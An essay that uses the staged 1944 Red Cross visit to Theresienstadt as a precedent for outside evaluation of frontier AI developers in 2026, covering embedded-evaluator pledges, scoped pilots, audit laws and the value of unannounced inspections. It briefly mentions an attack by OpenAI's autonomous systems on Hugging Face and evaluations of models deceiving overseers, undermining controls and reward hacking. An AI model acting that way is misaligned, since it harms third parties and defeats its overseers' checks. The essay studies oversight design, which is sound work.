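# The 1944 Red Cross visit to Theresienstadt as a precedent for staged inspections of AI developers

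## The 1944 visit and how it is known

On 23 June 1944 three foreign visitors spent a day in Theresienstadt, a walled town in German-occupied Bohemia that the SS, the Nazi organisation in charge of the camps, used as a ghetto for Jews. One was a delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral body in Geneva that inspects places of detention and reports on them. The other two came from Denmark. The SS had spent months preparing the town for them, and all three later described good conditions. By the day of the visit, about 70,000 people had left Theresienstadt on deportation trains, and very few of them survived the war, but the ICRC delegate wrote that people who entered the town did not normally go on to other camps.

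An inspection is a visit by outsiders to a site to learn about its conditions. An audit is a check of an organisation's records, systems or claims against a stated standard, and it may not involve a visit. In either case, the people in charge of the site can put up a showcase, a part or state of the site that they prepare for visitors and present as typical of the whole. Outsiders now carry out both kinds of check on frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the developers have a large say in what those outsiders see. The comparison with the 1944 visit concerns how people design inspections and implies no moral likeness between the SS and AI companies.

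### The ghetto

Theresienstadt is the German name of Terezín, an eighteenth-century fortress town about 32 miles north of Prague, where the Germans opened a ghetto on 24 November 1941. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Theresienstadt (Terezín) Ghetto* describes it as mainly a transit camp for Czech Jews. Nearly 74,000 of them arrived, many for only days or weeks, and the SS deported about four in five to ghettos, killing sites and camps further east, where most of them died. From October 1942 all the large transports went to Auschwitz.

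In June 1942 the SS also began to use the town as an "old-age ghetto". It sent elderly Jews there from Germany and Austria, along with decorated veterans of the First World War and some well-known people. Officials told them they were going to a spa town or a retirement home. Almost half of the elderly German and Austrian prisoners died there of starvation and the diseases that came with it. The third use, as propaganda for foreigners, became prominent in 1944 and is partly why people still sometimes think Theresienstadt was a mild place.

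About 140,000 Jews came to the Theresienstadt ghetto between November 1941 and 20 April 1945. About 34,000 died there, and the SS deported about 88,000, of whom 3,500 survived. Around 18,000 of the 88,000 were deported in the autumn of 1944, after the visit, so the SS had already deported about 70,000 when the visitors arrived. Some accounts give a total of 155,000 arrivals because they include another 15,000 prisoners who came in the last weeks of the war from camps that the SS was evacuating.

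A small SS staff ran the ghetto, commanded from February 1944 by Karl Rahm. Most prisoners never dealt with a German. The SS made a Jewish Council of Elders handle housing, food and work. Adolf Eichmann's office in Berlin set the number of people to be deported and the date, and the SS then made the council choose the names. Paul Eppstein, from Berlin, was the council's chairman in 1944, and the SS presented him to the visitors as the town's mayor.

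### Who wanted a visit, and why the SS agreed

The ICRC was the first to ask for a visit to Theresienstadt. Roland Marti, the head of its delegation in Germany, began sending information about the place to Geneva in August 1942, and suspected that it was a concentration camp. The Germans soon let the ICRC send in medicine and parcels, and in September Marti asked to visit to check whether these reached the right people. The Germans refused. According to *What did he really see?* (Palmieri, 2026), an account by the ICRC's historian based on its archives, nothing changed until June 1943. That month the German Red Cross went to Theresienstadt and recommended that the ICRC make its own visit.

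Accounts differ on what the German Red Cross thought of Theresienstadt. Palmieri writes that it found conditions acceptable. According to the chronology in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Theresienstadt*, its delegation told colleagues in Switzerland that conditions were harsh. The museum's version seems more likely, since an organisation under Nazi control had little reason to invent bad news about a Nazi ghetto. If it is right, people in Switzerland had a truthful description a year before the ICRC's own delegate got in.

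The pressure for a visit that mattered came from Denmark. In October 1943 the Germans tried to round up the Danish Jews. About 7,000 escaped by sea to Sweden, and the Germans captured fewer than 500 (Kirchhoff, 2013, *Holocaust i Danmark*). The first captives reached Theresienstadt on 5 October, and 470 arrived in total. The Danish Foreign Ministry first asked to visit them on the night of the round-up and kept repeating the request.

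The Reich Security Main Office, the SS headquarters to which Eichmann's department belonged, had practical reasons to respond to questions about 470 people. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Theresienstadt*, an article on the Red Cross visit, explains that German diplomats worried about their country's standing in Denmark and Sweden, that the army wanted Denmark quiet, and that Germany hoped to keep buying ball bearings from Sweden. Kirchhoff adds that Werner Best, the Reich's plenipotentiary in Copenhagen, needed Danish officials to keep cooperating with him if he was to succeed in his post. The ICRC had nothing comparable to bargain with. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Shoah Outtake with Maurice Rossel* explains that the German government kept the ICRC out of the concentration camps because it held that the prisoners there lacked the rights of captured soldiers.

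But pressure only partly explains why the SS agreed to a visit. The Czech educational site holocaust.cz's *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross* dates the security office's first favourable answer to June 1943, before any Danish Jew was in the ghetto, and treats it as an attempt to discredit the growing number of reports that Germans were murdering Jews. The two explanations are compatible, since Danish insistence made a visit harder to refuse, and a visit on the right terms offered the SS a chance to discredit those reports.

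At the end of 1943 the security office ordered the ghetto's staff to prepare for the visit, and the work became known as the Beautification (Verschönerung). The Germans postponed the visit five times between that autumn and the following summer. In mid-May 1944 the SS deported about 7,500 people to Auschwitz so that the town would look less crowded. By Palmieri's account, the ICRC got permission on 19 June, twenty-two months after Marti's first messages to Geneva and four days before the visit. Nathalie Peeters, writing for the Belgian association Mémoire d'Auschwitz (2022), dates German consent to May. Both dates may be right. According to holocaust.cz, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, approved a visit once the May transports had gone, and word could well have taken weeks to reach the ICRC.

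The events that followed are clearer. On 10–12 July the SS murdered thousands of Theresienstadt prisoners held in a separate section of Auschwitz, many of whom had arrived on the May transports. In August and September a film crew shot a propaganda film in the ghetto. The SS shot Eppstein on 27 September. The next day it resumed large deportations, and by 28 October eleven trains had taken about 18,000 people to Auschwitz, including many who had appeared in the film. About 11,000 prisoners were left in the ghetto, down from about 28,000 on the day of the visit.

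### The visitors and their reports

The ICRC sent Maurice Rossel, a young Swiss doctor from its Berlin delegation. He had visited camps and hospitals for captured Allied soldiers but had never dealt with civilian prisoners of the Nazis. Frants Hvass headed a department of the Danish Foreign Ministry, according to the European Holocaust Research Infrastructure's catalogue entry for his papers, *Frants Hvass, Privatarkiv*. Eigil Juel-Henningsen was a senior official in the Danish health ministry and represented the Danish Red Cross. SS officers, a representative of the German Red Cross and Eppstein accompanied them.

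Rossel wrote his report when he got back to Berlin. He used the form the ICRC had taught him for prisoner-of-war camps, with headings such as housing, food and medical care. He judged the housing satisfactory and the people properly dressed, and noted that some of the food was impossible to find in Prague. Peeters quotes his summary of the place as an almost normal little provincial town. According to holocaust.cz, he also wrote that the SS police left the Jews free to organise their administration as they saw fit, and that Theresienstadt was a "final camp" from which nobody normally went elsewhere.

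Rossel saw the clothes he described, and his description was probably accurate for the streets and rooms on his route that day, though it was misleading about the rest of the ghetto. But he could not see on a day's walk whether people left the camp. To find that out, he needed transport records or prisoners who could safely answer him, and he had neither. Eppstein gave the visitors statistics on the ghetto's population, deaths and rations, which holocaust.cz describes as manipulated. The worst error in the report, the remark that Theresienstadt was a final camp, was therefore a claim that the visit gave Rossel no means of checking.

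The Danes did no better at seeing through the performance. According to Kirchhoff, all three men reported home on the good conditions in the town. But Hvass and Juel-Henningsen wrote with sympathy for the prisoners and with more restraint, and they left open the most important question, whether Theresienstadt was a transit camp. Juel-Henningsen's report was a little less trusting than Hvass's. The three reports otherwise largely agree, but the visitors had compared their impressions right after the tour, so the reports are closer to one opinion than to three independent ones.

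The Danes may also have had a different aim from Rossel's. Historians have argued over whether the SS fooled them or they chose to play along, but Kirchhoff thinks this is the wrong question. In his view, the two officials went to help keep the Danish prisoners alive and put that ahead of everything else, including giving the world an accurate account. Judged by that aim, they did rather well. The Danish prisoners were the only national group the SS spared in the autumn deportations, and in April 1945 Swedish Red Cross buses took out 423 people, nearly all of them from Denmark. It is hard to say how much the visit contributed. Kirchhoff credits steady Danish pressure on the German authorities, of which the visit was one part, but the surviving German records contain very little about why the exemption held.

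An inspector who wants continued access, or wants to protect particular people inside, has a reason to write mildly even if what he saw worried him. Someone reading the Danish reports in 1944 could not tell whether their mild tone came from restraint or ignorance.

### The sources and their weaknesses

Rossel's report survives in the ICRC's archives, so we don't have to rely on anyone's memory for its wording. It is good evidence of what the SS showed him and what he was willing to write, but it is nearly worthless as evidence of life in the ghetto outside the hours of the visit.

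Rossel took 36 photographs according to the Swiss historians Farré and Schubert (*L'illusion de l'objectif*, 2009), or 38 according to Palmieri. He had not asked for permission to use a camera, and the SS officers disliked it but let him continue for fear of making him suspicious. Decades later he still offered the pictures as proof and said he had been free to photograph whatever he liked. That may well be true of the streets he walked through. The pictures show children at close range, adults only from a distance, and a good deal of sport and music. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum now publishes several of them as images of a staged visit.

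Palmieri asks whether Rossel used some of the photographs to signal that he had not fallen for the show. Rossel spent five exposures on a drill by the ghetto's fire brigade, which had nothing to do with his task. In another picture he stands, blurred, in front of a bandstand while part of the audience looks at the camera instead of the orchestra. Nothing Rossel wrote or said afterwards supports Palmieri's idea, and the pictures have ordinary explanations. People will turn to look at a foreigner with a camera, and a bored visitor will photograph a fire drill.

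The public picture of Rossel owes a great deal to a single interview. In June 1979 the French director Claude Lanzmann filmed him for *Shoah*, his documentary on the Holocaust, after apparently turning up without warning during a family meal. Lanzmann left the interview out of *Shoah* and released it in 1997 as a separate film, *Un vivant qui passe*. Palmieri has compared it with the archives and found that both men got basic facts wrong:

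- Rossel said that he joined the ICRC in 1942. He offered his services in November 1943, started work in February 1944 and reached Berlin on 12 April.
- Lanzmann said that Rossel had been to Auschwitz in 1943, before he saw Theresienstadt, and the subtitle of the published transcript repeats this. Rossel went to Auschwitz at the end of September 1944, three months after Theresienstadt, and did not get past the entrance.

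According to the transcript, Rossel also misremembered the length of the visit as two or three hours at most. Lanzmann had to tell him that he had come at about ten in the morning and left towards six, and had to remind him of the date.

The errors about dates make the case against Rossel look stronger. In the interview's version, he had lived in Germany for two years and had already seen Auschwitz when he entered Theresienstadt, which makes his blindness look almost deliberate. According to the archival dates, he had been in the country for ten weeks. The museum's teaching page on the interview repeats the year 1942 and includes a question about what Rossel absorbed during his "years living in Nazi Germany".

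Accounts differ on whether Rossel knew that the visit was staged. Palmieri says there can be no doubt that he did. Camp commandants always had notice of ICRC visits, Rossel had seen how they used it, and in his report he several times expressed astonishment at how good everything looked. The museum's article on the visit says that the inspectors "were taken in", partly because they expected to see starving people in the streets, as in the ghettos of occupied Poland, and saw none. Rossel's own answer, given to Lanzmann in 1979, lies between the two. He said that everybody at the ICRC understood that an invited delegate would see an exceptional camp, but that he had not sensed at the time that it was a farce. He had taken it for a real camp for rich and prominent Jews who had bought their safety, and he said he still thought so. He held it against the prisoners that none of them had slipped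 him a note.

Rossel's version is ugly and comes from a man defending himself, but it fits the report better than Palmieri's does. Rossel had no need to assure Geneva that nobody left Theresienstadt if he wanted to hint at a fraud, but he might easily have done so if he expected some staging and badly underestimated how much lay behind it. Palmieri's account calls for some caution because he publishes on the ICRC's own site, though he also criticizes the institution. He writes that it left the visit out of its 1946 account of its work in the concentration camps and made Rossel a scapegoat decades later, after Lanzmann's film had brought the episode back to light.

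The prisoners are the best witnesses to what the visitors missed. Ralph Oppenheim, one of the first Jews to get back to Denmark, described in testimony published in 1945 how the commandant had threatened the Danish prisoners the day before the visit. He thought anyone "ought to have been able to scent that the painting was fresh". Another survivor remembered that summer, after the visit, as "the best time we had in Terezín". The Beautification did bring some relief to those who remained, so some of the improvements a visitor noticed were real. An internal report on the visit also survives. EHRI lists it as *Interní zpráva o návštěvě MKČK v Terezíně z června 1944*, under subjects including football, music, propaganda and typhus.

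Prisoners' testimony has its own bias, since it depends on who survived to give it and how the SS had treated them. The Danes lived better than most prisoners. They received food parcels from home from about the end of February 1944, many of them were given better quarters that summer, and they were spared the transports. The study *Aspekte des Alltagslebens dänischer Juden in Theresienstadt* notes that envious prisoners of other nationalities made the parcels almost legendary, and that many people came to believe the Danes had never gone hungry. But dozens of Danish prisoners died in the ghetto, most of them before the parcels began to arrive regularly.

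Later summaries need checking against each other even on simple points. The museum's older article lists two delegates from the ICRC and one from the Danish Red Cross. Its newer chronology lists one from the ICRC and two Danish officials, which matches the delegates' names. The account on holocaust.cz dates the deportation of the Danish Jews to October 1944, which cannot be right because the deportation helped bring about the visit, four months before that date.

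## Outside checks on frontier AI developers at the end of 2026

Most outsiders who examined a frontier AI developer in late 2026 needed the company's permission, much as the ICRC had needed Germany's, and negotiated the terms of their work with the company. A few laws had begun to require outside checks or to let governments demand them.

Anyone can test a model once a company sells access to it, but those tests reveal little about how the company trained it, what its unreleased models do, or whether its staff act on warnings. To learn those things, an outsider needs the company's cooperation or a legal power to compel it.

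### Testing before the pledges

Developers had invited outside testers for years. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* reports that the company has supported independent tests of early checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, it had outside groups test, among other things, whether the model could deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems.

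*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, gives a less flattering picture of outside testing. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, writes that until recently outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. By then a company's own staff may have been using the model for a long time, and many of the risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It argues that the problem arose much earlier in development, so no test of the final checkpoint could have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be one of the evaluators that companies let in, but its point about timing seems right to me, since models can do harm before release.

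Some companies had already voluntarily gone further. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participant gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The participants also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI, and they approved which parts of it METR could disclose.

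### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reported that the evaluators would get desks, badges and access to Anthropic's training and safety procedures. They could publish their key findings without editorial control from Anthropic, including what access they had and had not received. Nolan described the access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026).

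The promise came just after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about human extinction, and after the Hugging Face attack had alarmed people across the field. Within hours of the promise, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, and OpenAI head Sam Altman backed the plan. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

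Ough suggests that the plan might last because it could discourage legislators from intervening. A company hoping to avoid intervention has good reason to let evaluators in, but much less reason to show them anything damaging.

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer for weeks or months. Access like an employee's is attractive because employees learn a lot that nobody would think to put in a file for visitors. They read internal messages and hear about problems before anyone has written them up. But "access like an employee's" is vague, because a new recruit in marketing and the head of a safety team can see very different things.

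### The Forum's five conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for outside evaluators, tried to pin the promise down six days later. More than 100 people signed its open letter in a personal capacity, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The letter cites posts by Amodei, Musk, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as calls for embedded evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) contains five demands:

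1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. The company should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them reveal where they disagree with each other or with company staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies should keep non-disclosure agreements narrow, let evaluators talk directly to the board, and redact only for a limited time and for a few stated purposes, such as security and privacy.
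4. Companies should not punish evaluators for unflattering findings. This includes protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that evaluators can count on even after bad news.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties. They should be able to use the systems, data, tools and rooms open to senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, and to talk to relevant staff one to one.

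The fifth condition specifies which employee the evaluators should resemble. It would also give them the records and private conversations with witnesses that Rossel lacked. None of the five conditions concerns advance notice. This omission may be reasonable for evaluators who work in the building every day, but a company that admits them only for short, scheduled assignments could prepare for their arrival.

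Several signatories work for organisations that hope to be embedded, including METR and the research lab Transluce. The letter's demand for secure funding could serve their interests, but its ban on other significant business with the companies would cost some evaluators money.

### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on the day the letter came out. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which Accenture will evaluate models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning how far they behave as their developers intend. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it fits the Forum's first condition less obviously than a nonprofit would.

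On 15 October 2026, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six people, with company equipment and workspace.

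Three weeks later the team produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. NPR reported that the assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. If Anthropic had wanted only a showcase, it probably would not have let outsiders examine this subject.

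### OpenAI's pilot and the gap between pledge and practice

OpenAI began by saying what it wanted outsiders to look at. Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) that on 22 September the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for it to fix problems before they publish. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named four organisations for a pilot:

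- Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months. As set out in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors, and whether their reasoning would give them away.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It has also preliminarily agreed to assess the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.
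- Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, on OpenAI's internal alignment tests. It wants to know how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

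Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the assessors credible and the investigations valuable, although he thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work. He also concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment. Transluce agrees about its own part, writing in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

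The assessors have scoped access, meaning access limited in advance to named systems, records, people or questions. Transluce, for example, can ask for more as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

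OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI's reply has some merit, since Anthropic had also said in September that nobody had set standards for what embedded evaluators should see, and a company with valuable secrets has reasons to start small. But Altman had promised something fairly specific, and OpenAI could have delivered it without an industry standard. The Forum had also published a usable set of conditions two months before the pilot.

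The pilot is also short. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least once a quarter. Transluce intends to return in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, but has not settled the details with OpenAI.

By 4 December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo might therefore be unable to tell whether models could act against users or whether the safeguards would catch them (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). That is a serious weakness in an assessment meant to answer those questions. Still, Apollo's agreement lets it explain the limits on its work in public, so its readers will at least know about them, unlike readers of the Danish reports in 1944.

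### The White House accord

Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented its pilot as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge. The accord is a voluntary agreement between the US government and six companies: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal reported in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) that President Trump and the companies signed it on 29 September, and that it had no dates at first. Microsoft did not sign, although the Forum had counted its chief executive as a supporter of embedded evaluation.

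The deadlines came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor to do the same, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, adds that each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance. Google therefore has the same year-end deadline to hire an auditor as Anthropic and OpenAI.

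Stan pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and Faisal pointed out that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. The controls are supposed to monitor models around certain "critical areas", but the companies and the government have yet to define these fully, according to the Chinese news report *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (IT之家, 2026). The published commitments also contain nothing about what an auditor may see, whom it may question or what it may publish.

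It is unclear who counts as an auditor. Anthropic describes the original pledge as a commitment to work with outside "auditors or evaluators", which its METR team seems to satisfy. Under the December wording, companies will "hire" an auditor. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI and plans to stay six weeks, so OpenAI can hardly be said to have hired it to monitor model safety. A company that wanted to meet the deadline with little effort could sign a contract with almost any outside firm on 30 December.

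### What the laws require

Illinois has the strictest audit rule among the American state laws passed in 2026. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, SB 315 requires frontier developers to have independent third-party audits every year and sets rules for access to the results, their retention and their publication. Developers could therefore no longer refuse to be audited. But the Coalition, an advocacy group that offered input on the bill, does not mention any right for auditors to arrive unannounced, choose their own samples or question staff. Because the audits are annual, developers can also prepare for them even without knowing the exact date.

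California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices, relies on them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and gives government bodies some power to verify their claims. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. As passed, the law does not require outside audits or give anyone a right to inspect a developer's offices, with or without notice. It also gives outside assessors no right to choose what to examine or to interview employees, though it protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

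The other state laws deal with the auditors rather than the developers. By the Transparency Coalition's account:

- California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for organisations that verify AI companies' claims.
- California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered people and companies from offering AI audits.
- Virginia's HB 797 tells a state commission to study the licensing of such auditors and recommend legislation.

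These measures could make auditors more competent and easier to hold responsible for bad work. As described, none of them by itself gives an auditor access to a developer, so questions about surprise visits, samples and interviews do not yet arise.

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission more direct powers. Article 91 lets it demand documents and other information from providers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate an EU-wide risk. It can require technical access, including to source code, and fine a company that refuses. The Commission therefore has considerable choice over what it examines, but each request must state its purpose and set a deadline, which gives the company notice. Neither article provides for site visits or for interviews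 with employees chosen by the evaluators.

Article 75 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, gives the Commission's AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Under EU product law, those powers include unannounced on-site inspections. They could in principle apply to a chatbot on sale in Europe, but they seem poorly suited to examining an unreleased model at a laboratory in California.

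The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. It does not define what that means in practice, so evaluators and companies still have to bargain over it.

### Audits, demonstrations and tours

Some outsiders visit an AI company for a demonstration or a tour, not to check it. In a demonstration, the company picks the model and the task, and on a tour it picks the rooms and the people the guests meet. Guests can learn something from either one. Somebody who watches a model write a working program knows that it can do so at least once, but not how often it fails or what the company tried before the guests arrived. The 1944 visit was much closer to a tour than to an audit, and the problem was that Rossel reported it as an inspection of the whole place.

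An auditor needs some control over the evidence and must be able to report that the company fell short. The OpenAI pilot gives its assessors part of this. Transluce can run some of its own tests on the models it has access to, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining. Visitors on a tour can do neither. An audit also needs a stated standard. The Transparency Coalition draws a comparison with accounting, but accountants can measure a company's books against established rules, and AI auditing is still far from having such rules. The auditors under the White House accord are due to be in place by 31 December, a month before the companies have to finish writing their own minimum internal standards for their controls.

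## Advance notice and time to prepare

In an announced inspection, the inspected party knows the date in advance. At Theresienstadt the SS also had a say in the date. Because the visit was repeatedly postponed, the SS had about six months to prepare, while the ICRC, by Palmieri's account, had four days.

### Rebuilding the town

Some of the staging began before the visit was planned. According to holocaust.cz, the Germans renamed the ghetto a "Jewish settlement" in May 1943 and began to publish its daily orders on decorative posters, presented as information from a self-governing administration. A bank opened the same month and issued worthless notes. Over the summer, civilian street names replaced military-style letters and numbers. By this dating, the street names were in use before the 1944 campaign, though some summaries count them as part of it.

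The heaviest work came after Karl Rahm took command on 8 February 1944. Prisoners mended the roads and cleaned the buildings. They laid a lawn and planted rose bushes in the central square, which had been closed to Jews. Facing History and Ourselves' *Terezín*, a text for schools, puts the number of bushes at 1,200. Prisoners also built a music pavilion and a playground. The barbed wire came down, and new signs pointed to a café, a post office and a swimming pool.

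Much of this was sham. The shops displayed goods that the Germans had confiscated from prisoners on arrival, according to holocaust.cz's *The makeover of the Theresienstadt ghetto*, and Arnošt Lustig, then a prisoner, recalled that the goods were not really for sale. About a month before the visit, one building became a school, but no lessons ever took place there. Other parts were real but were given a new setting. Prisoners had been performing the children's opera *Brundibár* since September 1943 and eventually gave 55 performances, but the hall where the visitors saw it was built for the occasion.

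The SS also abolished the compulsory salute, moved the curfew back to 10 p.m. and let prisoners use more of the town. Lustig remembered an SS squad leader, Rudolf Haindl, smiling for the camera and no longer insisting, as he had the day before, that Jews greet him from three steps away.

Prisoners also renovated rooms, especially on the ground floors that the visitors would walk past, and the SS moved selected people into better quarters. One of those moved, S. van den Bergh, got a freshly painted room in the Hamburg barracks with his wife. The night before the visit, they had just gone to bed when a man arrived with a table and chairs. An hour and a half later, another man set up a ladder over her bed to hang curtains. A woman brought a carpet and tablecloths before five in the morning, and at half past five a gardener came with flowers.

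### The May deportations

Less than six weeks earlier, the SS had used the same barracks to assemble people for deportation to Auschwitz. Yad Vashem's *Transport Dz from Theresienstadt, Ghetto, Czechoslovakia to Auschwitz Birkenau* describes the first of the three May transports. On the morning of 13 May, the chosen prisoners received written orders to report the next day with no more than 50 kg of luggage. On 15 May, a train left with 2,503 men, women and children.

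By 18 May the three trains had taken 7,503 people, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. The SS had counted about 40,000 prisoners in a census the previous November and had deported about 5,000 in December. About 28,000 were left on the day of the visit, so the May trains had taken roughly one prisoner in five, which made the remaining crowding much easier to hide.

Accounts disagree about whom the SS deported before the visit. Facing History and Ourselves writes that it deported young men and women, to support the claim that Theresienstadt was a place for the old. According to holocaust.cz's account of the makeover, the SS removed people whose bodies showed the effects of long imprisonment, so that the visitors would meet healthy ones. The passenger list for the first train, *Transport Dz* on holocaust.cz, fits neither account well. It includes a six-year-old, Margita Theumannová,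 but also many people born in the 1870s, so the SS did not send only the young.

The SS at first kept the May deportees alive in a separate section of Auschwitz known as the family camp. Rudolf Höss, who had commanded Auschwitz, claimed in 1946 that this camp was meant to calm the people still in Theresienstadt. According to Yad Vashem, evidence found by the historian Otto Dov Kulka suggests that it was a second showcase, for any delegation that asked to see Auschwitz. Himmler's permission for the visit covered one labour camp as well as the ghetto, and according to holocaust.cz, he probably meant the family camp. If so, the SS had prepared an answer for a visitor who asked where the deportees had gone. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum reports that the SS had already murdered almost 3,800 of the camp's earlier prisoners in March 1944. Less than three weeks after Rossel's tour, it murdered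 thousands more.

Of these preparations, the square and the hall took months, while the flowers, the furniture and Haindl's change of manner took a night. The deportations took six days from the first written orders to the last train, although somebody must have arranged the trains earlier. A visitor who gave only a week's notice would have found a shabbier town, but the SS might still have had time to deport 7,500 people.

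### What a favourable result is worth

A good report on a site is informative only if a bad site would have had trouble earning one. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of the result if the site is good, divided by the probability of the same result if the site is bad. To update a belief, an observer multiplies the odds that the site is good by this ratio:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if good) ÷ P(pass if bad)

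Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a site is good and knows that a good site passes inspection 90% of the time. If a bad site passes only 20% of the time, a pass is 4.5 times as likely at a good site as at a bad one (0.9 ÷ 0.2), and it raises the observer's confidence that the site is good from 50% to 82%. If time to prepare raises the bad site's chance of passing to 80%, the ratio falls to 1.125 (0.9 ÷ 0.8), and a pass raises the observer's confidence to only 53%. The observer then learns almost nothing from the visit, even if the inspectors worked just as hard and described everything accurately.

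A good site will prepare too, but a pass after long notice is still almost no evidence that a site is good. If preparation lifts a good site's chance of passing from 90% to 98%, a pass raises the observer's confidence that the site is good from 50% to only 55%. A failure becomes much stronger evidence that the site is bad. Because 2% of good sites fail and 20% of bad ones do, a site that fails has only a 9% chance of being good.

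The observer's initial estimate also matters. An observer who gives a site a 10% chance of being good should raise that to only about 11% after it passes an inspection that 80% of bad sites could also pass. By June 1944, reports that the Germans were murdering Jews had been reaching the outside world for some time, so people in Geneva had good reason to start with an estimate well below 50%.

These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for a ghetto or an AI company. They also depend on what the inspector wants to find out. Paint and roses make a site more likely to pass an inspection of its housing, but they have no bearing on whether trains are deporting people. On that question, a pleasant tour had a ratio close to 1, meaning it was about as likely with deportations as without them, whether or not anybody had prepared for the visit.

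### Studies of announced and unannounced inspections

The calculation assumes that notice helps bad sites much more than good ones. Hospitals provide the best test of this because outside surveyors regularly check them against set standards, a process called accreditation. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reported a randomised trial in 23 of Denmark's 30 public hospitals. The researchers gave every hospital a date for a meeting between the surveyors and its managers, so all of them expected a survey in the two days before it. The surveyors kept to that timetable at 11 hospitals and arrived about three months early at the other 12.

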